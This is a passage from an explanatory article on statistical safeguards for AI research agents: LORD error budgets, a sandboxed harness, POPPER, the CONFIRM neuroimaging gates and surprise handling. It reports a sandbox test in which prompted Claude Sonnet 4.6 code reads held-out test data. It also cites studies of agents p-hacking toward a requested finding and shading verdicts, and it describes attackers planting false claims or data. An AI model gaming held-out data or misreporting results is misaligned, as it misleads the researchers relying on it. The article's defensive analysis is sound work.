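threshold(*t*) = γ(*t*) × *W*₀ + (α − *W*₀) × [γ(*t* − τ₁) + γ(*t* − τ₂) + …]

Here *t* is the number of the current test, α is the target FDR, *W*₀ is the initial wealth, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the numbers of the earlier tests that produced discoveries. The γ values are fixed fractions that add up to 1 and determine how quickly the program spends its wealth. The usual choice, with natural logarithms, is

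γ(*j*) = 0.0772 × log(max(*j*, 2)) / (*j* × *e*^√(log *j*)),

which gives γ(1) ≈ 0.0535 and γ(2) ≈ 0.0116.

With a target of 0.05 and initial wealth of 0.005, the first test has a threshold of 0.0535 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00027, because no discoveries have been made yet. A p-value of 0.00009 would pass that test.

That discovery earns a reward of 0.045, which LORD spreads over later tests. The second threshold is therefore 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535 ≈ 0.00247. A p-value of 0.048 fails, although it would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold. If the first test had failed, the second threshold would have been 0.00006.

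Sargsyan continues this illustration for three more tests:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Reject |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Reject |

A discovery makes the next test easier to pass because LORD limits the share of discoveries that are false, not their number. A longer list of discoveries can therefore contain more false ones.

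A false claim passes a threshold of 0.002 with probability 0.002, so the expected number of false discoveries is the sum of the thresholds applied to false claims. LORD keeps the sum of all thresholds at or below 5% of the number of discoveries, or 0.05 if there are none. Javanmard and Montanari used this idea to prove that the FDR stays at or below the target. The proof assumes that p-values for false claims are uniform between 0 and 1, and independent of one another and of the p-values for true claims.

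### The typed program, the harness and the sandbox

An agent could ignore LORD thresholds calculated by a library, so Sargsyan wrote the accounting in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler rejects a program if its parts have incompatible types. The type for research steps has a single operation for testing a hypothesis, which reads the current budget, runs the experiment, compares the p-value with the threshold and stores the new budget. Code that uses this type cannot get a decision without updating the budget, and it cannot replace the threshold with 0.05.

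The accounting still relies on correct p-values. A language model writes the code for each experiment, and that code might train on the test data, which would make the result look far too good. The model might also choose the wrong statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) finds that current agents may make subtle inference errors even when the hypothesis test is well defined.

For this reason, the Haskell program generates a fixed harness before the model writes anything. The harness gives the model's code one part of the data for exploration, then loads the held-out data and runs the test itself. Each hypothesis has its own held-out portion, because the model proposes new hypotheses after seeing earlier results and could gradually adapt to a reused portion. The drawback is that with ten hypotheses, each is tested on only a tenth of the held-out data.

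The test compares a new model's errors with those of a baseline on the same examples. If the new model is no better, each difference is equally likely to favour either model. The harness randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as favourable to the new model as the observed one.

The third layer is a sandbox, which runs the model's code in an environment where the held-out files do not exist. Sargsyan tested it with programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told where the held-out file was. One prompt rewarded only the score on the held-out data and told the model to load any test data it could find. Every working program written for that prompt read the file when run outside the sandbox, and none could read it inside. With an ordinary prompt, no program tried to read the file. The experiment tests the sandbox and is weak evidence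 of how often models cheat without encouragement.

However, the released orchestrator, which runs the whole process, does not yet call the sandbox. The harness passes only exploration data to the model's code, but nothing prevents that code from opening the held-out file by its path. The sandbox also cannot hide public benchmarks that come with software libraries, since code can rebuild the data without opening any file. None of the programs in the test did this.

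The model also supplies the baseline. If the baseline is very weak, almost any change will look like an improvement, and the program will accept a statistically sound p-value for a result with no scientific value. More generally, rules in code apply only to what passes through that code. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that its agent's answers became less accurate when it wrote on a forum without a template.

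### The simulation and the proofs

In Sargsyan's simulation, LORD reduced the FDR from 41% to 1.1%, well below the 5% target. It also reduced recovery (statistical power) from 64% to 29%. On average, the program accepted about 58 of the 200 true hypotheses and fewer than one false hypothesis.

But a fixed threshold of 0.05 is a weak baseline. Under the simulation's assumptions, a fixed threshold of 0.00026 would also have accepted 29% of the true hypotheses, with an FDR of about 1%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which sets a single cutoff after seeing all the p-values, would have accepted about 40%, with an FDR of about 4.5%. LORD has the advantage of working without a lucky choice of threshold or a complete list of p-values.

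In *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) proved that a less cautious version of LORD, with a reward of the full 0.05 for every discovery after the first, has the same guarantee. Sargsyan's program gives a reward of 0.045 for every discovery.

Sargsyan also produced machine-checked proofs, in which a computer verifies every step. One shows that the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5% of the expected number of discoveries, counting a run with no discoveries as having one. This differs slightly from a limit on the FDR, which is the average of a ratio rather than a ratio of averages. Another proves the limit on the FDR itself, but only for thresholds that do not respond to earlier discoveries. For the rule the program uses, the full guarantee still depends on Javanmard and Montanari's conventional proof.

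Sargsyan found settings in which rounding made a threshold exceed the remaining wealth by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and separately proved that this cannot happen for up to 10,000 tests with the settings used in the experiments. The experiments ran on the Haskell program, which gave the same thresholds as the verified code in 200,000 steps but has no such proof.

None of this proves that the p-values are valid. Sargsyan lists their validity as the one requirement that the system assumes. An early version of the harness did not meet this requirement, because it used a t-test that treated 30 results from overlapping parts of the data as independent. When there was no real difference, this test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 37% of trials, compared with 4.9% for the test that replaced it.

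In a case study on classifying wines, the old test produced p-values below 0.0001 for three of five proposed improvements, and all three passed their LORD thresholds. With the new test, none came close to passing. One of the three, rescaling the input data, does help on this dataset, so the old test exaggerated the evidence but did not always reach the wrong answer. The new test had very few examples in this case study. On a larger dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the system accepted all three real improvements and did not accept either of the two changes that had no effect.

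### POPPER and e-values

Sargsyan's harness can fix the test in advance because every hypothesis concerns a change to a model. For a broader claim, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", someone has to decide what to measure. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, leave this to language models. Their system, POPPER, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. It works in rounds:

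1. A design agent proposes an experiment that should show no effect if the main claim is false. It sees the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data.
2. Another model judges whether the experiment really bears on the claim, and discards it if not.
3. An execution agent writes the analysis, chooses a statistical test and reports a p-value.
4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.

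An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. Madras and colleagues compare it to the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the assumption that there is no effect. If that assumption is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large sum is evidence of an effect.

If there is no effect, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10. Multiplying e-values is equivalent to staking all the money from one bet on the next, so with a permitted error rate of 10%, POPPER accepts a claim once the product of its e-values reaches 10. The error limit holds even if the agent decides after each result whether to continue, which is not true of ordinary p-values.

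The formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is *e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ fixed between 0 and 1. The published example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*. For ZAP70, the first experiment gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, which brought the product to 2.67. The third experiment failed. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and an e-value of 23, so the product passed 10 and POPPER accepted the claim. Huang and colleagues report a final value of 30.78, which is what the formula gives if the failed experiment counts as p = 1.

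They tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from six fields, and on two sets of claims about genes that regulate immune proteins:

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| True claims accepted | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| False claims accepted without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

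The error rates are close to the 10% limit or below it, but the last row shows how much they depend on a model's judgement. Without the check in step 2, irrelevant experiments counted as evidence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 23% of false claims on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2. The program always applies the threshold of 10, but models decide which results count toward it. Huang and colleagues examined 128 failures and found that the most common cause, at 36%, was a misinterpreted p-value.

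POPPER also limits errors for each claim separately and does not control the FDR. If only a tenth of the claims it tests are true, most of those it accepts will be false, as with the LLM judge in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

Madras and colleagues applied an e-value version of BH to the results of language-model searches. The FDR fell to around their 10% target, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. Unlike LORD, this procedure does not need the tests to be independent, which suits an agent that investigates many related questions.

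### Planted claims and planted data

An error budget works well against planted claims when the data are sound. Suppose an attacker plants 99 false claims in an agent's reading, and the agent tests each on sound data before it reaches a true one. At a fixed threshold of 0.05, about five would pass. With LORD, the chance that any would pass is below 0.2%.

The flood does make true effects harder to detect, because the failed tests use up wealth. By the hundredth test, the threshold has fallen to about 0.000002, less than a hundredth of its starting value. A true effect of the kind in Sargsyan's simulation would then pass only 14% of the time, compared with 29% if the agent had tested it first. Ramdas and colleagues call the extreme case "alpha-death", when the wealth is so low that the system can no longer make discoveries. An attacker could therefore use false claims to stop true ones from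 passing.

Planted data are a more serious problem. The guarantees for LORD and POPPER both assume that small p-values are rare when a claim is false. That assumption fails when someone has altered the data to show the effect.

Suppose a public file lists the yields of 200 pairs of chemical batches, identical except that one batch in each pair received an additive. The additive does nothing, so the treated batch had the higher yield in 100 pairs. An attacker swaps the two yields in 40 of the other 100 pairs, so the treated batch now appears to have the higher yield in 140.

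An agent downloads the file, and a program randomly sets aside 100 pairs as held-out data. The program then calculates how likely the held-out result would be if each batch had an even chance of winning. The table shows a typical result for each version of the file:

| | Honest file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs won by the treated batch | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| p-value | 0.54 | 0.00004 |
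| LORD's first threshold (0.00027) | Reject | Accept |
| e-value, with κ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 80 |
| POPPER's threshold (10) | Not reached | Accept |

With unaltered data, a useless additive would pass LORD's first threshold at most 0.027% of the time. With the altered file, it passes for about 78% of the ways the program might divide the pairs. Under POPPER's rule, the e-value of 80 would be enough even if two earlier experiments on unaltered data had given p = 1, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 20.

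As with the altered hiring data, every part of the system worked correctly, but the conclusion was false. Holding data back protects against an agent that adapts its hypothesis to the data, but the attacker altered the file before the program split it, so both parts contain the same false pattern. If the held-out pairs had come from another laboratory, about 50 of the 100 would have favoured the additive and the claim would have failed the test.

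POPPER's measured error rates do not cover planted findings. Huang and colleagues created false claims for the test by randomly shuffling columns of the data, which removes any real relationship. An attacker instead adds a false relationship to the data. Sargsyan's simulation has the same limitation because it drew the p-values for false hypotheses evenly between 0 and 1.

A few such files can push the FDR far above its target. If 20 altered files added 20 false discoveries to the 58 true ones in Sargsyan's simulation, about 26% of the accepted claims would be false, but the program would still show a budget within the 5% limit.

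A planted discovery also adds wealth. In the earlier example, a success on the first test raised the second threshold from 0.00006 to 0.00247, and a false success would have raised it by the same amount. Ramdas and colleagues use "piggybacking" for a run of bad decisions made possible by earlier rewards. But this is a much smaller problem than the planted discoveries themselves. Each reward adds at most 0.045 to the combined thresholds of all later tests, so 20 planted discoveries would directly cause fewer than one further false discovery on average.

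Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, measured the effect of tampering on BH. Their attacker knew which hypotheses were false and could change a few of 1,000 p-values. Changing one raised the FDR from about 9% to 75% when the real effects were weak, but only to 14% when they were stronger. When effects are weak, BH accepts few claims or none, so a single planted result can make up most of the accepted claims. In a test on real credit card transactions, changing 20 of 1,000 p-values raised the share of fraud alerts that were false from 9% to 31%.

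Some statistical tests can tolerate limited tampering. In *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, Saha and Ramdas (2024) construct e-values that remain valid when an attacker has altered up to a chosen fraction of the data. In the simplest case, they do this by limiting how much any single observation can change the total.

In the additive example, a test that allowed for changes to 20% of the pairs would not accept the claim, because that much tampering could give a useless additive 70 wins in 100. An attacker might also swap yields to hide a real effect. For a test to distinguish a useful additive from a useless one despite that much tampering in either direction, the useful one would have to win in more than 90% of honest pairs. If it won less often, the same altered file could have come from a useful or a useless additive, and no statistical test could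 tell which.

The user also has to choose the fraction in advance, and nobody knows the right figure for a file from a public repository. If an attacker invents the whole file, the falsified fraction is 100%, which is more than any such test can allow for.

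## Neuroimaging claims: five coded gates against LLM judges

A false conclusion can pass a sound statistical test even when nobody has altered the data. Suppose most patients in a brain study were scanned at one hospital and most healthy volunteers at another. If the two scanners measure volume slightly differently, the patients' brains will appear to differ from the volunteers', and the resulting small p-value will pass an error budget. The scanning site is then a confound, and correcting for the number of tests does not remove it.

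*CONFIRM*, published in November 2026, describes a system of the same name in which code decides whether an agent may report a finding from brain scans. The researchers also gave LLM judges the same evidence as the code, so the paper is an unusually direct comparison of enforced rules and model judgement.

### A plan frozen before the results

In CONFIRM, a language model turns a research question into a plan that a program can read. One plan asks whether the hippocampus, a region important for memory, is smaller in people with dementia. It specifies:

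- the groups to compare and the expected direction of the difference;
- the covariates, which are variables the analysis adjusts for (here age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner);
- a first dataset for the main analysis and a second for replication;
- how many tests the agent will run, in this case one;
- the threshold for each gate.

A program checks the plan's format, locks the plan and stores its hash, a value calculated from the plan's contents that changes if anyone edits them. Other code reads the outcome data and runs the analysis only after the plan is locked and its hash stored. The model therefore can't choose a different outcome or drop a covariate after seeing the result.

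*Inference after coding agents* gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. They sometimes corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which analyses to count after looking at the data. A complete plan written in advance would prevent this selection, but it would also remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

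Agents can also distort the final verdict. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent mainly changed its verdicts, not its estimates. In 5 of 20 runs, the other adopted a rule that counted either of two results as support, compared with 1 of 20 runs without the instruction. CONFIRM prevents both by calculating the verdict from thresholds in the frozen plan.

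### The five gates

The search history and multiplicity gate corrects for the number of tests. It uses the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's log, and the measurements the code analysed. If the plan declares one test but the log contains 20, the p-value must be at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This is the equal division described earlier, not a running budget. The gate also withholds a claim if nobody recorded how the agent arrived at it.

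The confound gate uses a program to test whether the predictor, such as diagnosis or age, is associated with scanning site, scanner, magnetic field strength or processing software version. If any of these variables is associated with the predictor and the analysis doesn't adjust for it, the claim fails. Listing the variable as a covariate is enough to pass, so the gate doesn't check how well the adjustment worked.

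Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. By default, the power gate requires an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. For a simple comparison of two groups, that takes about 175 people in each.

For the stability gate, code repeats the analysis in 24 ways, covering every combination of with or without head size, with or without site, three treatments of extreme values, and two types of regression. At least 60% of these versions (15 or more) must give a significant result in the expected direction. A version that crashes counts as a failure.

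The replication gate fits the same model to data from different people. The effect must have the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication dataset named in the plan.

These rules apply to claims about a single measurement. Claims about patterns across the brain go through the same five gates but with different criteria, such as how closely the patterns match in the two datasets.

Users choose one of three standards before they see any results. Screen requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full requires all five. Only Full can label a claim "confirmed".

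### One claim and four software versions

One claim was that, among cognitively normal people, older age goes with larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The plan adjusted for sex, head size and site, but the dataset's curators had processed the scans with four versions of the FreeSurfer software, and the version was associated with the participants' age. Part of the age effect could therefore have come from differences between versions. The confound gate withheld the claim.

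CONFIRM then gave the model the name of the missing variable and the parts of the plan it had to keep. The model proposed three revisions, all of which added the software version as a covariate. One made no other change. Another also replaced ventricular volume with a pattern across six brain regions, and the third also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over. A validator rejected the third without running it because that age group was not on the list of permitted subgroups.

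The other two revisions passed every gate, even after a correction for all the analyses tried during the search, and they also passed on held-out data. The original plan failed on the held-out data, but it still left out the software version, so it could have failed for that reason, as before.

Here the rule caught a poor argument for the original conclusion and gave the model enough information to fix the argument. The repaired analysis supported the same conclusion, so the rule did not catch a false belief.

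### The benchmark and the judges

The researchers built a benchmark, NeuroClaimBench, with 489 claims. Each has a frozen plan and fixed data. They designed 150 of the claims as controls with a deliberate flaw, which a system should withhold:

| Type of control | Flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Site-confounded | The groups come from different sites in unequal proportions | 42 |
| Broad-search | The claim is the best of many tests, with no correction | 42 |
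| Random-label | The diagnoses are shuffled | 42 |
| Underpowered | The sample is too small | 21 |
| Nonreplicating | The effect does not appear in the second dataset | 3 |

Most of the other 339 claims had too little published evidence to determine the right answer. The main scores use 70 of them, 51 that the literature supports and 19 that it does not. Two language models assigned these labels from published studies, a third settled disagreements, and human experts made the final decision. The labels therefore describe the literature, which may be wrong.

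The researchers compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report. Two were LLM judges running on GPT-5.5. The direct judge read the evidence and gave a verdict. The other was a panel in which the model played a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and a methodology expert, and all three had to support a claim. The panel was adapted from a neuroimaging agent described in *NeuroClaw Technical Report* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). That agent's own checks mostly concern whether the software ran properly and produced valid files.

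The other two methods were fixed rules. The first, a significance filter, accepted any claim whose effect had p < 0.05 and the expected direction in every dataset. The second came from a medical imaging system described in *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026). This rule labels a claim as supported if the p-value is below the threshold and the effect has the expected direction.

All four methods received the evidence that CONFIRM used. It included the effects in both datasets, the results of the alternative analyses, the power, the number of declared tests, and how strongly each site or scanner variable was associated with the predictor.

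### What each method accepted

Some of the methods work only on claims about a single measurement, so the literature columns in this table cover 46 of the 70 claims.

| | Literature-supported claims accepted, of 31 | Literature-unsupported claims accepted, of 15 | Flawed controls accepted, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| Significance filter | 52% | 13% | 28% |
| Direct LLM judge | 55% | 20% | 29% |
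| NeuroClaw panel | 48% | 13% | 23% |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 61% | 40% | 3% |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 48% | 13% | 1% |
| CONFIRM-Full | 48% | 13% | 0% |

The alternatives accepted between 23% and 38% of the controls, while CONFIRM accepted at most 3%. Nearly all of the LLM judges' errors involved one flaw, site confounding. The published percentages imply that the panel accepted 33 of the 42 site-confounded controls and the direct judge at least 41. The judges did slightly better than CONFIRM-Screen on the other 108 controls, of which the panel accepted one, the direct judge two, and CONFIRM-Screen about five.

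The judges accepted the claims even though they had figures showing that site was associated with diagnosis. However, the researchers did not test a judge whose prompt explicitly said to withhold any claim that leaves out an associated site variable. A judge with that instruction might have done much better, so the experiment does not show that a model couldn't apply the rule.

The two fixed rules did no better with site confounding. The VERITAS rule accepted all 42 of those controls and the significance filter accepted 41, because neither checks for confounds. A coded rule therefore protects only against the flaws it checks for.

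CONFIRM had no such advantage on claims from the literature. CONFIRM-Full and the panel each accepted 15 of the 31 supported claims and two of the 15 unsupported ones. On the full set of 70, which includes claims about patterns across the brain, CONFIRM-Full and the direct judge each accepted 41% of the supported claims. CONFIRM-Full accepted two of the 19 unsupported claims and the judge accepted four, but that difference could easily be chance.

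### Which gates made the difference

The researchers removed one gate at a time from CONFIRM-Full and measured how many more claims it accepted, in percentage points:

| Gate removed | Literature-supported claims | Literature-unsupported claims | Flawed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounds | +2 | 0 | +24 |
| Replication | +8 | +26 | +2 |
| Power | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Multiplicity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

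Without the confound gate, CONFIRM-Full would have accepted about 24% of the controls, nearly the same share as the panel. Its advantage on the controls therefore depends on that gate, a single rule about recorded site and scanner variables.

The replication gate mattered most for claims from the literature. Without it, about four more supported claims would have passed, but so would about five more unsupported ones, even though the set contained far fewer unsupported claims.

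Removing the multiplicity or stability gate changed nothing. This doesn't show that either gate is useless, because one flaw can trip several gates, and removing a single gate measures only what the others would miss. For example, a lucky result from a broad search will usually also fail to replicate. Still, the benchmark gives little reason to prefer five gates to three. CONFIRM-Replicate, which has no power or stability gate, accepted only about 1% of the controls and did exactly as well as CONFIRM-Full on the 46 literature claims.

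The exact thresholds seem to matter less than which gates are present. When the researchers changed the thresholds one at a time, CONFIRM-Full still accepted no controls.

### Controls built to match the gates

CONFIRM was almost certain to score at or near 0%, because the controls break the same rules that its gates check. A site-confounded control omits a site variable that is associated with the groups, and the confound gate rejects any plan with that omission. An underpowered control has less than 80% power to detect the reference effect, which is the power gate's own criterion. EviBound had a similar advantage, because its score required the same evidence as its gate. The test does show that the code works as intended and that the judges often miss a flaw that is easy to define. It provides little evidence about flaws that no gate was written for. Even for flaws of the same kinds, zero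 out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

Some of the control claims may be true, because only the random-label controls contain no real effect by design, and a study with too few people can still reach the right conclusion. "False support" on the controls therefore means that a system accepted a claim it should have withheld, whether or not it was true.

A second comparison of code and judges has a similar problem. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) altered tables from two machine-learning papers so that the numbers contradicted a claim, for instance that one method beats another on every dataset. Their coded checker found all 553 faults, a direct LLM judge found 342, and a judge with a calculator found 319. But He and colleagues had built the faults from comparisons the checker could express, and had already translated each claim into a form it could test.

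The scoring also made the judges look worse than they were. In 127 of its 211 misses, the direct judge correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different error in the table. Scored only on whether the claim held, it was right in 458 of 504 cases. That result is also hard to interpret, because the claim was valid in only 19 of the 504 cases, so a judge that rejected every claim would have been right in 485.

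The more persuasive result came from errors that nobody had planted. He and colleagues ran the checker on 243 claims from 33 machine-readable research records, most of which came from published papers. It could test only 54 of the claims (22%), and it found eight that the recorded evidence contradicted. Two were previously unreported numerical errors in published papers, and both papers' authors confirmed them. According to the text of one paper, a method trained 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the paper's table gave a ratio of 8.66. Four other contradictions came from mistakes an AI system had made when converting papers into records.

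### Flaws that the rules do not cover

CONFIRM's confound gate checks for four technical variables. It would not detect that patients had moved more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, or had taken a drug that changes the measurement, unless the plan required adjusting for that difference. The researchers acknowledge that passing the gates does not establish that a finding is biologically true.

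Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe an error that the rules of another neuroimaging platform, Brain Researcher, failed to catch. Its agent was testing whether schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every significant result as support, including results in the opposite direction, which made support for the hypothesis appear almost universal.

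The platform's automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. With correct scoring, only 12 of 24 analyses supported the hypothesis, and all 12 came from two of the four connectivity measures. The researchers then added a check on the direction of the effect. CONFIRM already has such a check, but there are presumably other errors that neither team has encountered yet.

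Chen and colleagues later tested their review process on 60 constructed cases, and it accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. They built the set after adding the new check, and they say the result measures internal consistency, not how often flawed claims would escape in real use. The same caution applies to CONFIRM's controls.

### Published findings that CONFIRM withholds

CONFIRM-Full withheld 30 of the 51 literature-supported claims, or 59%. According to *CONFIRM*, 87% of those 30 failed to replicate in the second dataset, so withholding them may have been correct. The published effects could be false, or real but too small to detect in these datasets.

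Calling them failed replications is slightly misleading, though. About 22 of the 30 also failed the multiplicity gate, which applies to the first dataset, so at least 18 must have failed both gates. In most cases, then, the evidence was already too weak in the first dataset.

Requiring a significant result in two datasets also rejects some true findings. If each dataset has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it 64% of the time. If a second replication dataset must detect it too, the chance falls to 51%.

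How much a user should trust an accepted claim depends on which false acceptance rate applies. Suppose one in ten of an agent's claims is true and CONFIRM-Full recovers 41% of the true ones. If it accepts 11% of false claims, as it did with the literature-unsupported set, about 70% of the claims it accepts will be false. It accepted none of the controls, and at that rate none of its accepted claims would be false. The 11% comes from only two claims out of 19, and the literature may be wrong about those two, so the real figure could be very different. But the unsupported claims probably resemble an agent's ordinary output more closely than controls with one deliberate flaw do.

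### Results on new data

The researchers also let CONFIRM run by itself on 289 plans, most of them based on questions that GPT-5.5 had proposed. CONFIRM-Full confirmed 74 and withheld 215. They then retested most of these plans on held-out data from other participants:

| Result on held-out data | Initially confirmed, 65 claims | Initially withheld, 144 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all five gates | 16 (25%) | 5 (3%) |
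| Passed the replication gate | 41 (63%) | 22 (15%) |
| Failed the power gate | 39 (60%) | 72 (50%) |

Only 16 of the 65 confirmed claims passed again, but this exaggerates how many were wrong. Of the 49 that failed, 22 failed only the power gate, which means the held-out sample was too small, not that the effect was absent. However, 24 of the 65 failed the replication gate, which they had all passed the first time, so "confirmed" is a strong word for these claims.

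The difference between 63% and 15% is the best evidence for the gates, because nobody designed the held-out data to match them. It suggests that CONFIRM separates findings that tend to recur from findings that don't. But a confound that the gates don't cover could appear in every dataset and make a false effect recur too.

The researchers next asked GPT-5.5 to revise the 215 withheld claims, with up to three rounds and five proposals per round. They compared three kinds of feedback: notice that the claim had failed, that notice plus the model's own critique, and CONFIRM's diagnosis of which gates had failed and what the model had to keep unchanged.

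| Feedback | Model calls | Revisions that passed every gate | Share of tested revisions that also passed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 765 | 49 | 7% |
| Self-critique | 1,301 | 54 | 9% |
| CONFIRM's diagnosis | 653 | 70 | 17% |

The specific diagnosis worked best and needed the fewest calls. Even so, 83% of the tested revisions failed on new data, although they had passed every gate during the search with a correction for all the attempts. This failure rate justifies CONFIRM's practice of labelling such revisions exploratory until they pass on held-out data.

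The search could also have given the model a way to get around the gates. To test this, the researchers let it revise the 150 controls to try to make them pass, with up to ten rounds of ten proposals. Of the 10,716 revisions that ran, none passed. This result is more informative than the original score on the controls because the model could add a missing confound to a plan, so the confound gate alone did not guarantee a failure.

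### Auditing an existing agent

CONFIRM can also check an agent's claims after the agent has finished, but only if someone fixed and timestamped the plan before the results were known. When the researchers required both the NeuroClaw panel and CONFIRM-Full to accept a claim, the share of controls accepted fell from 23% to 0%. The combination still accepted every literature-supported claim that the panel had accepted, which is the more interesting result because adding a second requirement can only reduce the number of accepted claims.

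In another test, the agent wrote 280 plans. CONFIRM accepted 80 of them, and 16 of those were also supported on held-out data. The agent then revised the claims that CONFIRM had withheld. With CONFIRM's diagnosis, the totals rose to 105 accepted and 25 supported. With self-critique, they rose to 99 and 18. The diagnosis helped, but about three quarters of the accepted claims still lacked support on held-out data.

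### What the model still decides

The model no longer decides whether to report a finding, but it still writes the original plan, proposes revisions and drafts the summary. The summary is the easiest part to control, because a program compares its numbers and labels with the analysis record and discards any that differ. The validator also prevents revisions from changing the predictor, expected direction, datasets or thresholds, and from dropping a covariate.

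The model has more freedom in the original plan, where it chooses the outcome, the groups and the datasets. Any bias in those choices stays in the plan when the program freezes it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) finds that telling an agent about a belief, without asking for any particular result, can shift its analysis towards that belief. An agent that has read a planted finding might likewise write a plan that favours it. The multiplicity gate would not count alternatives that the model considered but never ran.

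The researchers did not test CONFIRM against planted data. Its replication gate could stop a false effect planted only in the first dataset, but this depends on where the second dataset comes from. In the ventricle example, both sets of participants came from the same collection of scans, so an attacker who altered that collection could have produced the false effect in both.

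## Independent retesting before a finding changes the theory

CONFIRM's replication gate can't catch a fault that both of its datasets share. Physicists had a similar problem in 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result had a significance of six sigma, more than particle physicists require for a discovery. The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got 62 nanoseconds. A loose fibre-optic cable in the timing system had caused the error in both measurements. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, later found that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light.

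Some research agents revise their theories after every surprising result, so a false result caused by a loose cable could mislead them for the rest of a run. *TRIAGE-PIEVO* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a surprising result to choose its next experiments but keeps the result out of its theory until independent tests support it.

### A discovery or a fault

The agent builds on PiEvo, which Pu, Lin and Chen (2026) described in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization*. PiEvo keeps a list of principles, general statements that narrow down what is worth trying. In one task, it designs a microscopic coil that should respond as differently as possible to left- and right-handed light. A principle might be that tight coils with many closely spaced turns work best. From this, a language model derives a testable hypothesis, such as a coil with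 a radius of 60 nanometres and six turns spaced 20 nanometres apart. An evaluator, here a program that approximates the physics, then scores it.

PiEvo also predicts each score from its current best principle. If the result is far from the prediction, the language model proposes a new principle to explain it, and PiEvo adopts the new principle if it explains the whole history of results better than the current one. That history includes the surprising result, so if the result was a faulty measurement, fitting it still counts in the new principle's favour.

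Li and colleagues measure surprise as the distance between the result and the prediction, divided by the expected size of the error. They list six faults that can produce a large surprise: noise, a broken device, a failed run, an inaccurate evaluator, an unfamiliar input and gradual drift. Only a seventh cause, a new mechanism, justifies changing the theory.

They conclude that the size of a surprise carries no information about its cause. This is too strong, because faults and discoveries may tend to produce surprises of different sizes. A chemical yield of 300%, for example, is almost certainly a fault. But size alone can't establish the cause, since a corrupted evaluator and a real discovery can produce the same number.

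### How sure to be before revising

Let *q* be the probability that a surprising result comes from a real mechanism. Let *L*_FR be the loss from a false revision, which means changing the theory because of a fault, and *L*_FM the loss from missing a real mechanism. Revising the theory has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*_FR, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of *q* × *L*_FM. Revising is therefore better when

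(1 − *q*) × *L*_FR < *q* × *L*_FM,

which rearranges to

*q* > *L*_FR / (*L*_FR + *L*_FM).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false revision is 19 times as bad as a missed mechanism, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. In that second case, at *q* = 0.9, a real mechanism is nine times as likely as a fault, but revising still has an expected loss of 1.9, compared with 0.9 for waiting.

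Li and colleagues do not give a ratio, but they argue that a false revision is much worse than a missed mechanism, because it distorts every later prediction while a missed mechanism only delays a discovery. But a delay can become a permanent loss if the agent has only 24 experiments, as it did in their main tests. A false revision also does less damage if the system can undo it, as theirs can, which is a reason for a lower threshold.

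The formula shows why changing the theory should require stronger evidence than choosing the next experiment. The program uses fixed checks to make the decisions and never calculates *q*.

### Three checks and what each permits

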